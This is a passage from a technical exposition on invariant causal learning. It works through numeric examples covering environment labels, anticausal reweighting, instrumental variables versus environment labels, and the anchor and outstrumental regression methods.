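Having many environments does not guarantee that a flexible nonlinear model will drop the spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. Hardly any training examples fall outside that region, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions. But nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment fall outside it, and on those the model behaves like ERM. The theorem does not show that training would find this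 representation, but its existence means that a near-zero penalty across many sites is weak evidence that a neural network has dropped the spurious features.

### Merging values and adding variables

The fixed-mechanism condition must hold for every partition of Z, while Condition 2 needs only one partition that exposes each spurious feature. Adding detail to Z creates more partitions, which makes Condition 2 easier to meet and the fixed-mechanism condition harder to meet.

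Any function of a valid Z is also valid, so merging its values keeps the label mechanism invariant, but it can hide variation in the spurious association. Suppose a drug matches the disease in 80% of cases at two hospitals and 90% at two others. If each region contains one hospital of each kind, and all the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, the rate is 85% in both regions and the association no longer varies. Peters and colleagues prove that merging environments can only shrink the set of causes that invariance identifies. They suggest either choosing the merger in advance or trying several and combining the results, with a stricter significance level to account for the extra tests.

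Wu and colleagues recommend merging conditions when each has too few samples, and in their study of gene knockouts they pooled all the perturbed samples into one environment. Small environments also distort the penalty, because classifiers fitted separately to each environment fit noise. Fitting p probabilities separately in each of K identical environments lowers the training loss by roughly p(K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits per record by chance alone, where n is the total number of records.

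Suppose 1,000 records from process A come from 20 equally large hospitals, ten with each of the two rates of agreement for the drug. The exposure alone requires two probabilities, so it has a chance penalty of about 0.027 bits per unit of λ. This is more than twice the real penalty on the exposure and drug together. The method then selects the exposure alone for almost no value of λ. Below about 14 it keeps the drug as well, and above that it selects no features. Merging the hospitals into the two correct groups cuts the chance penalty to 0.0014 bits, and the method then selects the exposure alone for any λ between about 22 and 260.

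In an experiment that fits this account, Lin and colleagues divided a simulated map into four blocks. The spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of cases in two blocks and 70% in the other two. ZIN automatically merged the blocks with the same rate. Its worst test accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 82.2% for IRM with the four blocks as environments. The researchers suspect that the overlap between the blocks made the four-way division less effective.

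Using several variables can reveal spurious associations that one variable alone does not. Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was spuriously associated with gender, and gave ZIN other annotations as metadata. With one annotation, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with gender as the environment label, reached 75.0%. But one of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may be partly an effect of the label because smiling lifts the cheeks. The improvement shows that the seven annotations were useful together, but not that each was valid.

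Variables that look harmless separately can be invalid in combination. Suppose the clinic that signs off sick patients' scans on the same day and healthy patients' scans 30 days later keeps this routine for years. Apart from the first and last month, half the scans on any scan date belong to sick patients, and so do half the scans on any sign-off date. Either date alone therefore carries almost no information about the diagnosis, but the two together determine it, because the gap between them is 0 days for sick patients and 30 for healthy ones. A flexible partition function that receives both dates can separate the sick from the healthy, and the penalty then applies to the invariant features.

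## When the label causes the features

The conditions so far treat X_v as causes of the label. In many tasks, the label causes the features instead. A disease produces the signs that a doctor looks for, and the kind of animal determines the shape in a photograph. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguished predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effects, which they called anticausal learning. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that in an anticausal task the features may include no causes of the label, so a predictor restricted to those causes would have no features to use. X_v then has to mean the features that the label produces in the same way in every environment.

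The stable quantity is now P(X_v given Y), and P(Y given X_v) can change even though nothing about X_v has changed. Suppose a disease produces a visible sign in 90% of cases, and 10% of people without the disease show the sign too. Half the patients at a referral hospital have the disease, compared with 10% at a screening clinic. Among 1,000 patients at each site:

| | Cases with the sign | Non-cases with the sign | P(Y = 1 given the sign) |
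|---|---|---|---|
| Referral hospital | 450 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Screening clinic | 90 | 90 | 0.5 |

By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of disease by nine at both sites, but the odds start at 1 in the hospital and 1/9 in the clinic. If each site supplies half the records, ZIN's penalty on the sign is 0.062 bits per unit of λ, more than four times its penalty on the spurious feature in process A. Invariant causal prediction rejects both the empty set and the sign, so it returns no features.

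### The conditions with the arrow reversed

The smallest graph for this case has Z → Y → X_v and Y → X_s ← Z. The requirements on Z become:

- Z may change how common each label is.
- Z must not change how the label produces X_v, so X_v must be independent of Z given Y.
- Z must change how the label produces X_s, so the distribution of every spurious feature given Y must differ for at least two values of Z.

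Conditioning on Y instead of X_v changes which links to Z are harmful. Each row of the table adds one link to a graph in which Z is otherwise connected only to X_s.

| Added link | X_v causes Y: is Y independent of Z given X_v? | Y causes X_v: is X_v independent of Z given Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Z affects Y | no | yes |
| Y affects Z | no | yes |
| A hidden variable affects Z and Y | no | yes |
| Z affects X_v | yes | no |
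| X_v affects Z | yes | no |
| A hidden variable affects Z and X_v | yes | no |

The two columns are opposites. In the anticausal case, a hospital is a valid environment label if it attracts sicker patients for unrecorded reasons, but not if its camera blurs the sign. A scanner chosen after a provisional diagnosis can also be valid if the doctor reached that diagnosis without using the sign. Doctors usually do use such signs, in which case X_v affects Z.

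*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) names three relevant differences between sites. Prevalence shift changes how common the disease is, manifestation shift changes how the disease shows itself in the body, and acquisition shift changes how the scanner records the body. Prevalence shift is harmless under the reversed conditions. Manifestation shift violates those conditions if it affects X_v, and Castro and colleagues see no way to correct it without strong assumptions about the form of the change. An analyst would hope to find acquisition shift, as long as it alters only the spurious part of the image.

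The variation condition also matters more here. When X_v causes the label, a method can in principle separate causes from effects, but when X_v and X_s are both effects, they differ only in whether their relation to the label changes. A method can detect only the changes that occur across the values of Z. If every training site uses the same brand of scanner, the method can't distinguish an artefact of that brand from a sign of the disease.

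### Reweighting to equal label frequencies

Methods such as IRM and ZIN look for a stable P(Y given features), which prevalence shift destroys. An analyst can restore it by weighting each example in environment e by

P_0(Y) / P_e(Y)

where P_0 is a reference distribution of the label, the same for every environment. The weighted data in environment e then have the distribution P_0(Y) · P_e(X_v given Y). If the label produces X_v in the same way everywhere, this product does not depend on e, and neither does the weighted P(Y given X_v). That is the fixed-mechanism condition again.

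With a reference prevalence of 0.5, each case at the screening clinic gets a weight of 5 and each non-case a weight of 0.56. The 90 cases and 90 non-cases with the sign then count as 450 and 50, the same as at the hospital, and P(Y = 1 given the sign) is 0.9 at both sites. A spurious feature remains unstable after weighting. If a drug matches the disease in 90% of patients at the hospital and 80% at the clinic, the weighted probability of disease given the drug is 0.9 at the hospital and 0.8 at the clinic.

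Weighted averages are noisy when a label is rare. At a site with ten cases among 1,000 patients, each case gets a weight of 50, and a weighted average over the site is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 40 patients.

Reweighting makes a stable cause look unstable when label frequencies differ between environments because the distribution of X_v differs. Suppose an exposure causes a disease, and at every site 75% of exposed patients and 25% of unexposed patients have it. If half the patients at one site are exposed and 10% at another, the prevalence is 50% at the first and 30% at the second. The risk among exposed patients is already the same at both sites, so no correction is needed. Reweighting the second site to a prevalence of 50% raises that risk to 87.5% there but leaves it at 75% at the first.

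Weighting to equal label frequencies works if X_v is independent of Z given Y, which can hold whichever of X_v and Y is the cause. In the earlier example of a device chosen after a provisional diagnosis, the exposure caused the disease, and the risk among exposed patients was 0.964 on one scanner and 0.25 on the other. Weighting each scanner's patients to equal label frequencies brings both figures back to 0.75, because the scanner depended on the exposure only through the disease.

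Reweighting makes the environments comparable during training, but it does not adjust the model to the disease's prevalence at a new site. A predicted probability of 0.9 for every patient with the sign is far too high at the screening clinic, where the correct probability is 0.5. If the prevalence at the new site is known, the predictions can be corrected with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the reference prior odds.

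### Matching the method to the causal structure

Researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of an invariant representation. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask which definition suits which problem. Their main example is a system that screens retinal photographs for a complication of diabetes at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affect the photographs but not the disease. These nuisance factors can still be associated with the disease, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see poorly.

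In their model, an unrecorded variable U links the nuisance factors to the label, and only the distribution of U differs between environments. They prove that this leaves three families of causal graphs, and for each family they derive an independence condition that a representation Φ must satisfy if it ignores the nuisance factors.

| Structure | Example | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: Y → X_v | Retinal disease from a photograph | Φ independent of the environment, given Y |
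| Confounded descendant: U → X_v → Y | Disease from a large set of medical tests | Y independent of the environment, given Φ |
| Confounded outcome: X_v → Y ← U | Whether readers find a review helpful | Φ independent of the environment |

IRM relaxes the independence in the confounded-descendant row, and IRM with label reweighting relaxes the independence in the anticausal row. In the confounded-outcome case, a hidden variable affects the label directly, as the genetic variant did earlier. There may be no single predictor that works well everywhere in this case, even after a method removes the nuisance factors.

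These independences are necessary but not sufficient, so a representation can satisfy the right one and still depend on the lighting. Enforcing the wrong one can increase that dependence. Wang and Veitch use this to explain why no invariance method consistently beats ERM on realistic benchmarks. They say that many of the tasks are anticausal and that most of the methods tested on them enforce something else. They offer this explanation after the results were known, so the results support it only weakly.

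Their own simulations, which are cleaner evidence, used a two-feature version of coloured MNIST with four training environments, in which shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 80% to 95% of the time. In the original dataset, both labels are equally common in every environment, so P(Y given shape) and P(shape given Y) are both stable and the data fit either causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that methods which match the distribution of the representation given the label could therefore solve coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

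Wang and Veitch instead let the share of one label vary from 10% to 90%. When the label generated the shape, plain IRM still relied on colour. For one of the two shapes, it gave the positive label a probability of 0.93 with one colour and 0.28 with the other. If colour matched the label only 10% of the time, as in their test environment, its accuracy would be 42.5%. With label reweighting, the probabilities were 0.76 and 0.75, and accuracy reached the optimum of 75%.

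They then reversed the causal direction, so that shape generated the label and the label frequencies varied because the shapes did. This time plain IRM found the right predictor. Reweighting lowered how often shape matched the label from 75% in every environment to 61% in two and 72% in the others, so the reweighted version learned to ignore both features. Balancing the labels before running IRM changes which causal structure the method assumes, and practitioners often do it without reporting it.

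An analyst who does not know the structure might try to learn it from the data. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) covers only the anticausal case. Its follow-up, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), presents a method that chooses among the three structures during training. The method measures how far a representation violates each of the three independences and shifts weight towards the one that is easiest to satisfy without losing accuracy. The idea is that the wrong independence forces a representation to discard useful information. In the exposure example, 75% of sick patients are exposed at one site and 25% at the other, so requiring the representation to be independent of the site given the disease would rule out using exposure.

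The method recovered the true structure on synthetic and partly synthetic data. It assumes that P(X), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) all differ between environments, which is a demanding assumption for a metadata variable. Two regions that differ only in how many people are exposed do not meet it. In that case, a drug that matches the disease in 85% of patients satisfies the anticausal independence and predicts better than the exposure does, so an algorithm could easily choose the wrong structure. As the scanner example shows, the choice of structure also identifies only an independence, which is all the training method needs, and not the direction of an arrow.

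### Two criteria for inferred groups

Label frequencies matter just as much when an algorithm constructs the environments. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that groups must meet when they are computed from the spurious features and the label, as in EIIL.

**Falsity exposure** requires that if a function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it carries no information about the label. Otherwise the best invariant predictor uses that function. This is a version of the variation condition that covers combinations of features, such as the total dose of two drugs, as well as single features.

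**Label balance.** The label proportions must be the same in every group. The reason is again Bayes' rule. For a predictor f that uses only X_v,

odds of Y = 1 given f in group g = [P(f given Y = 1) / P(f given Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1 in g) / P(Y = 0 in g)]

The first bracket is the same in every group because the groups depend on X_v only through the label. The odds are therefore equal across groups only if the second bracket is also the same in every group. If it varies, the invariance constraint rules out the predictors it is meant to select.

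The proofs assume that X_v and X_s are independent given Y. This holds in the anticausal graph and in X_v → Y → X_s, but fails if the invariant features affect the spurious ones directly.

EIIL's groups meet both criteria on coloured MNIST, where the labels and colours are symmetric, but they can fail either one on less symmetric data. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. Falsity exposure fails when there are two spurious features of unequal strength. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images and the position of a small patch matches it in 70%. The reference model follows colour whenever the two disagree, so EIIL splits the images by whether colour matches the label. The patch still matches the label in 70% of the images in each group,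 so the invariant learner keeps it.

Chen and colleagues propose SCILL, a method that aims to satisfy both criteria. It divides the data into strata within which the label is independent of the reference model's prediction, then weights each example by P(Y) / P(Y | stratum). In process A, an ideal reference model would produce one stratum for each value of X_s. Among examples with X_v = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.94 in one stratum and 0.35 in the other. After weighting, it is 0.75 in both.

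On digits with both the colour and the patch, SCILL with the IRM penalty reached 67.5% accuracy in a test where neither feature predicted the label. Without the weights, it reached 50.9%, about the same as EIIL's 51.0%. When models were trained on MNLI and tested on sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, SCILL reached 69.8% with the weights and 65.6% without them, while EIIL reached 65.4%. Adding label weights to EIIL lowered its accuracy on these pairs to 61.3%, so balance alone was not enough. SCILL's theory also requires a reference model that uses only spurious features, the same assumption that limited EIIL.

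### Tasks whose direction is disputed

Researchers disagree about the causal direction of even the standard examples. Schölkopf regards digit recognition as anticausal, because the writer intends a digit before producing the image. Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view in a dialogue between two fictional students, arguing that the image causes the label because people look at the image to produce the label. One student adds that the label can also come from another source, such as a biopsy of the tumour in an X-ray. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), a hidden state of the world causes both the image and the label. If the label records that state almost without error, the task is in effect anticausal.

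Castro and colleagues' practical test is whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could change a dermatologist's visual rating of "suspicious", so predicting the rating is causal.

Whether the label causes the features determines whether to reweight, even for the same patients and images. In the earlier example, the sign appears in 50% of patients at the hospital and 18% at the clinic. With accurate biopsy labels, the probability of a positive label given the sign is 0.9 at the hospital and 0.5 at the clinic, and reweighting makes the two equal. If annotators instead label the images by eye, marking 90% of images with the sign as positive and 10% of those without it, that probability is 0.9 at both sites, and reweighting would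 raise the clinic's to 0.97.

Many labels fit neither description. Castro and colleagues give the example of labels taken from radiology reports, because a radiologist may rely on blood tests as well as the scan. The label then depends on both the image and the disease, and in general neither P(Y given X_v) nor P(X_v given Y) is stable when the prevalence changes.

Ordinary errors in a biopsy label can also make reweighting unreliable. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) models medical images with the true condition as a cause of both the image and an imperfect recorded label. Suppose the recorded label is wrong for 10% of patients, whatever their condition. Of the patients recorded as sick, 90% have the disease at the hospital but only 50% at the clinic, where the disease is rarer and false positives make up more of the recorded cases. The sign therefore appears in 82% of recorded cases at the hospital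 and 50% at the clinic. After reweighting, patients without the sign still have a recorded disease rate of 0.18 at the hospital and 0.36 at the clinic. When prevalence differs this much between sites, an analyst needs to estimate the label's error rate before relying on the correction.

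## How an environment label resembles an instrument and how it differs

A feature X_v that causes the label Y may also share a hidden cause with it. A regression of Y on X_v then mixes the effect of X_v with that of the hidden cause. Economists and epidemiologists often solve this problem with an instrument, a recorded variable that shifts X_v for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause. For example, distance to the nearest college can be an instrument for the effect of schooling on wages if it changes how long people study and has no other link to what they earn. Instruments and environment labels are both side variables from outside the system, but a good instrument is often not a good environment label.

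### The three instrument conditions and their counterparts

*Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (Huang, Robinson and Locatello, 2026) defines a valid instrument by three conditions. In the table, X_v is the treatment and H is a hidden cause of both X_v and Y.

| Condition | Instrument | Environment label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Z and X_v are dependent | The relation between the spurious features and Y differs between values of Z |
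| Exclusion | Z affects Y only through X_v, if at all | The same |
| Independence | Z is independent of H | Z is independent of H among examples with the same X_v |

The relevance conditions differ most. In the graph X_v → Y → X_s ← Z, the hospital Z changes only how readily doctors prescribe a drug (X_s). Z is a valid environment label, but it can't be an instrument for the effect of the exposure X_v. We use an instrument to measure how much Y changes when Z changes X_v, but here the exposure is equally common at every hospital.

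The two independence conditions are similar, but neither implies the other. In the earlier insurance example, unrecorded income affects both insurance and disease, and insurance determines the hospital. Income therefore varies with the hospital, so the hospital is not a valid instrument for the effect of insurance. Among patients with the same insurance, however, income does not vary with the hospital, so the environment-label condition holds. Conversely, a valid instrument Z is independent of H overall but usually depends on H given X_v.

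### A valid instrument that fails as an environment label

Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let H and N be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = 2Z + H + N

Y = X + H

The effect of X on Y is 1, and Z meets all three instrument conditions. Going from Z = 0 to Z = 1 raises the mean of X by 2 and the mean of Y by 2, so dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives the correct effect. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives 1.33, because people with a high H have both a high X and a high Y.

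Now treat the two values of Z as environments. Anyone who knows X and Z also knows H + N, which equals X − 2Z, and the best guess of H is half of that sum. Hence

E[Y given X and Z] = X + (X − 2Z)/2 = 1.5X − Z

At X = 2, the expected value of Y is 3 in one environment and 2 in the other, although the same equation produces Y in both. This happens because X is a collider on the path Z → X ← H → Y. When Z = 1, X = 2 is average and gives no reason to expect H to be high or low. When Z = 0, the same value is unusually high, which suggests that H is high too. A stronger instrument makes the problem worse. Replacing 2Z with 4Z in the first equation would double the gap between the environments.

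The failure requires both a hidden common cause of X_v and Y and an effect of Z on X_v. Assuming that Z has no other link to Y or H, the four combinations are:

| | No hidden common cause of X_v and Y | Hidden common cause of X_v and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Z shifts X_v | valid instrument; label mechanism looks fixed | valid instrument; label mechanism looks different |
| Z does not shift X_v | not an instrument; label mechanism looks fixed | not an instrument; label mechanism looks fixed |

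In the bottom right cell, the relation between X_v and Y is stable but differs from the causal effect. If Z did not affect X in the example, the expected value of Y would be 1.5X in both environments. This relation is good enough for prediction as long as nobody intervenes on X.

Invariant causal prediction handles the example safely. It rejects both the empty set and {X}, so it returns nothing. ZIN does worse when an effect of the label is also available. Let S = Y + Z + noise, with standard normal noise, so that Z changes how Y produces S. With linear models and squared error, the ZIN objective has these components:

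| Features kept | Average loss | Penalty per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| X (the cause) | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| S (spurious) | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.17 |

ZIN keeps both features when λ is below about 3 and only the spurious one when λ is higher. If the hidden term in Y were independent of X, ZIN would select X alone for any λ above 24. The instrument is equally valid in both cases, and ZIN discards X, the right feature, only because of the hidden common cause.

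### Comparing residuals instead of conditional distributions

In the example, Y − X equals H, whose distribution does not depend on Z. Peters and colleagues use this fact to extend invariant causal prediction to hidden common causes. They assume that Y is a linear function of its causes plus a term that depends on H and noise, and that Z is independent of both. Their modified test accepts a set of features if some coefficients give the residual the same distribution in every environment. The original test also required the residual to be independent of the features, which is impossible when there is a hidden common cause.

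The mean of Y − bX rises by 2(1 − b) between the two environments, so it is equal in both only when b = 1. The modified test therefore rejects the empty set (b = 0), accepts {X} and returns X as a cause. The output contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the same as for the original procedure, because the residual under the true coefficients depends only on H and noise.

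The standard alternative is two-stage least squares, which first predicts X from Z and then regresses Y on the predicted values. Peters and colleagues list three requirements for it that their test avoids:

- Y must not affect X.
- The mean of X must differ between the values of Z.
- A single instrument can handle only one treatment.

The first requirement is stricter than necessary in a linear model. An instrument independent of H and the noise is uncorrelated with Y − X whether or not Y also affects X, so the ratio of the two changes is still correct.

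The other two are real limits. Suppose Z changes only the spread of X, so that X = H + N when Z = 0 and X = H + N + V when Z = 1, where V is independent noise with mean zero and variance 4. Two-stage least squares cannot estimate the coefficient because the mean of X is zero in both environments. However, the variance of Y − bX differs between them by 4(1 − b)², which is zero only when b equals the true coefficient, 1. Peters and colleagues prove that such a shift identifies any number of causes at once if the added noise varies in every direction and the test can detect every difference in distribution.

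They also expect the residual test to have an advantage with weak instruments, which barely move X. Two-stage least squares can amplify a small bias when the instrument is weak. If the mean of H were 0.1 higher when Z = 1, the estimated effect in the original example would be 1.05. If Z also raised X by only 0.1 instead of 2, the estimate would be 1.5. With the residual test, a weak instrument gives wide confidence intervals and few selected features, so no separate check of the instrument's strength is needed. But the intervals are wide only because there is too little information, and with enough data the residual test would converge to the same wrong values of 1.05 and 1.5.

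The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ordinary regression cannot find the right coefficients because the residual and the features are correlated, and a brute-force search over a grid of coefficients takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Wu and colleagues describe a faster variant, Hidden-ICP, which requires only that the average of X(Y − bX) be the same in every environment. In the original example, this average is 3 − 2b when Z = 0 and 7 − 6b when Z = 1, and the two are equal only at b = 1. The variant requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible when there are more features than observations.

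The residual test can also return a false cause when the original test would not. Suppose X has no effect on Y but Z has a direct one, so that Y = H + 0.5Z. Then Y − 0.25X has the same distribution in both environments. The residual test accepts {X}, rejects the empty set and wrongly returns X as a cause, while the original test rejects both sets and returns nothing. Peters and colleagues say that a direct effect of Z on Y usually only reduces power, but their argument concerns the original test. If Z also changed the spread of X, no coefficient could make both the mean and the spread of the residual equal across environments, and the residual test would return nothing too.

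### Distance to college as an environment label

Peters and colleagues used a typical instrument, distance to the nearest four-year college, as an environment label. Their dataset covers 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools and records 13 attributes, including test scores, family income and whether each parent graduated from college. The outcome is whether the pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two groups at the median distance, which was 10 miles. They applied the original procedure rather than the residual test for hidden causes, using a fast version that fits one logistic regression to both groups together and compares their average residuals.

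The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible feature sets. It rejected the empty set because the share of pupils who earned a degree differed between the two groups. For each feature, Peters and colleagues combined the confidence intervals from all accepted sets, so an interval could exclude zero only if every accepted set contained that feature. At the 90% level, only the intervals for test score and father's education excluded zero. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely.

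They justify the split on the grounds that distance to a college precedes the degree in time. This means distance can't be an effect of the label, but it could still be invalid in the other two ways.

Peters and colleagues assume that distance to college has no direct effect on whether a student earns a degree. This is hard to believe, because a nearby college lets a student live at home and save on rent. In studies of wages, an effect of distance on schooling makes distance a relevant instrument. *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling* found that men who grew up near a college had significantly more education, and that the gains were concentrated among those with poorly educated parents. But when schooling is the variable being predicted, as it is for Peters and colleagues, the same effect violates the exclusion condition unless it runs entirely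 through the recorded attributes.

The other threat is that families choose where to live. Suppose 60% of families near a college have parents who are ambitious for their children, compared with 40% of families farther away. Suppose also that, among pupils with the same recorded attributes, 40% of those with ambitious parents and 20% of the others earn a degree. Then 32% of such pupils near a college and 28% of those farther away earn a degree, even if distance has no effect on anybody. Heckman, Lochner and Todd, quoted on the economics site Econlib, report that most candidate instruments for schooling are correlated with cognitive ability. Controlling for pupils' test scores may remove much of that correlation, but it does not control for parental ambition.

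The best evidence that analysts can account for residential choice comes from *Community Colleges and Upward Mobility* (Mountjoy, 2021), which links school, college and earnings records for all of Texas. Among students from similarly urban neighbourhoods in the same commuting zone, distance to two-year and four-year colleges was uncorrelated with measures of ability that strongly predict college choices and later outcomes. This supports using distance as an instrument after detailed geographic adjustment, which a simple split at 10 miles lacks. Mountjoy also found that easier access to two-year colleges raises educational attainment overall, which makes the exclusion problem clearer.

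A fifth of the feature sets passed the test despite these problems, possibly because the test compares only average residuals. If family income also differs between the two groups, for example, its coefficient in the pooled regression can absorb part of the effect of distance. The two significant predictors are plausible, but the example is better evidence that the procedure can be run with instrument-like variables than that distance is a valid environment label.

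Environments can also help repair an instrument when families or populations differ between places. Huang and colleagues study genetic variants, which researchers use as instruments to estimate the effect of one disease on another. Ancestry can affect both the variants and the outcome, which violates the independence condition. Their method learns a representation of the variants that has the same distribution in every population, assuming that the valid part of the genetic variation is stable across populations and the part linked to ancestry is not. They prove that this can work only if the variants contain a valid component that is independent of the rest.

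### Continent as an environment label for fertility

The study of national fertility rates in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* uses a variable that few people would call an instrument. Its environment label is the continent, and the nine candidate causes include infant mortality, under-five mortality, education spending and GDP per person. The paper defines an environmental variable as one that is neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label, and lists several differences from an instrument:

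- An environmental variable need not affect any feature, so the analyst does not have to check whether it is weak.
- Researchers normally use an instrument when they already know the causal graph and want the size of an effect. They use an environmental variable to find out which features are causes. Thams divides the two approaches in the same way.
- One environmental variable can sometimes identify several causes, while two-stage least squares needs at least as many instruments as treatments.
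- An instrument can correct for a hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome, at least if its influence is linear. Invariant causal prediction may return nothing in that case.

At a significance level of 0.1, the procedure accepted three sets of features:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person

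No feature belongs to all three accepted sets, so the usual output is empty. Infant and under-five mortality are highly correlated, and either can stand in for the other. The paper therefore introduces defining sets, which are minimal sets that share at least one feature with every accepted set. The two mortality rates together form a defining set. If the assumptions hold, at least one of them is a direct cause of fertility with probability at least 0.9, but the data cannot show which.

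The paper also tested how well the accepted models predict changes on a continent left out of the training data. Their intervals, which had a guaranteed coverage of 80%, contained the actual change in fertility between 1973 and 2008 for 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest, a standard prediction method that used all nine features, did so for 61%. This is encouraging for prediction, but the accepted models' intervals were typically much wider, which makes coverage easier.

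The paper has to rule out an effect of fertility on continent and also assume that continent affects fertility only through the nine features. Religion, contraception policy and attitudes to family size vary by continent and are missing from the data. The paper acknowledges that its choices are debatable, and suggests adding measures of changing ideas or using time as the environment. It argues that missing causes usually leave no invariant set. Three sets passed the test, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have detected a violation.

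### Anchor regression

An analyst who doubts the exclusion and independence conditions can aim for stable predictions rather than the causal effect. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for this in *Anchor regression*. An anchor is a variable that nothing in the system affects but that may affect the features, the hidden causes and even the label. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes using environments as anchors by coding each one as a 0–1 variable.

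The method splits the squared error of a linear prediction into two parts. One is the variation of the residuals around their mean in each environment, and the other is the variation of those means between environments. It then minimises

variation within environments + γ · variation between environments

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, it uses only comparisons within environments, and as γ grows, it approaches two-stage least squares. In the example with X = 2Z + H + N and Y = X + H, the coefficient of X is (3 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from 1.5 to 1 as γ rises from zero to infinity. The table shows the average squared error after something shifts X away from its training mean. The two training environments are shifts of −1 and 1.

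| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within environments (γ = 0) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Two-stage least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however far X shifts, but it is the worst choice when X does not shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression has the lowest possible worst-case error over all shifts up to a size set by γ. In this example, that size is the square root of γ, or 2.24 when γ is 5.

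The guarantee still holds when the anchor directly affects the label. If Z also raised Y by 0.5, the coefficient would approach 1.25 as γ grew. The causal effect would still be 1, but 1.25 would be the best choice against large shifts in which X and Y move together as they did in training. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) describes this as a trade-off, because without the instrument conditions the data no longer identify the causal effect.

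Anchor regression therefore tolerates some violations of the fixed-mechanism condition that would mislead IRM or ZIN. But its guarantee covers only linear systems, and only shifts that add a constant to some variables in directions the anchor already shifted them during training. A reform that raises everyone's recorded score by the same amount is such a shift, but one that changes how strongly an exposure affects the score is not.

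### Using a label that changes the outcome mechanism

*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) uses a change in the outcome mechanism as the source of information, whereas other methods try to avoid or tolerate such a change. It assumes that X has the same linear effect on Y in every environment, while the influence of the hidden causes may differ. Every value of X must also occur in every environment.

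Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 1 point per unit of dose. Doctors give mild cases 1 or 2 units and severe cases 3 or 4, but nobody records severity. A mild case would score 10 without the drug. Severity adds 3 points at hospital A and 5 at hospital B, where nursing care is worse. The average scores are:

| Dose | Hospital A | Hospital B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
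| 3 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

If all four doses are equally common, a regression of score on dose gives a slope of 0.2 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B, so the drug seems to do harm. Outstrumental variable regression has three steps:

1. Estimate the average outcome at each value of X in each environment. These are the two middle columns.
2. Subtract the averages in one environment from those in the others. The effect of the drug is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels, and the difference that remains (the contrast) reflects severity.
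3. Regress Y on X while adjusting for the contrast and the environment. Among patients with the same contrast at the same hospital, one more unit of the drug lowers the score by exactly 1 point.

The hospital could not be an instrument here because doses are the same at both hospitals. Conversely, the method fails with the valid instrument from the earlier example. In that example, the expected value of Y is 1.5X in one environment and 1.5X − 1 in the other, so the contrast is −1 at every value of X and contains no information about H. The method would return a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1.

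Schur and colleagues prove that the method finds the true effect under two conditions. The **inclusion restriction** requires the contrast to determine the bias from hidden causes in the reference environment. It fails if severity adds 3 points at both hospitals. The contrast is then zero at every dose, and the method returns the misleading slope of 0.2. **Positivity** requires X to vary among examples with the same contrast and environment. It would fail if there were four grades of severity, each with its own dose and its own difference between the hospitals. The contrast would then determine the dose, leaving no patients with the same contrast but different doses to compare.

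An analyst can assess positivity by estimating the contrast and checking how much X still varies. No observational data can verify the inclusion restriction, because it concerns the part of the hidden bias that does not show up in the contrast. For instance, a second hidden cause with the same influence at both hospitals would cancel from the contrast and could still bias the estimate. Schur and colleagues bound the error for a single treatment by

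(standard deviation of the hidden bias that the contrast does not explain) / (standard deviation of X that remains after adjustment)

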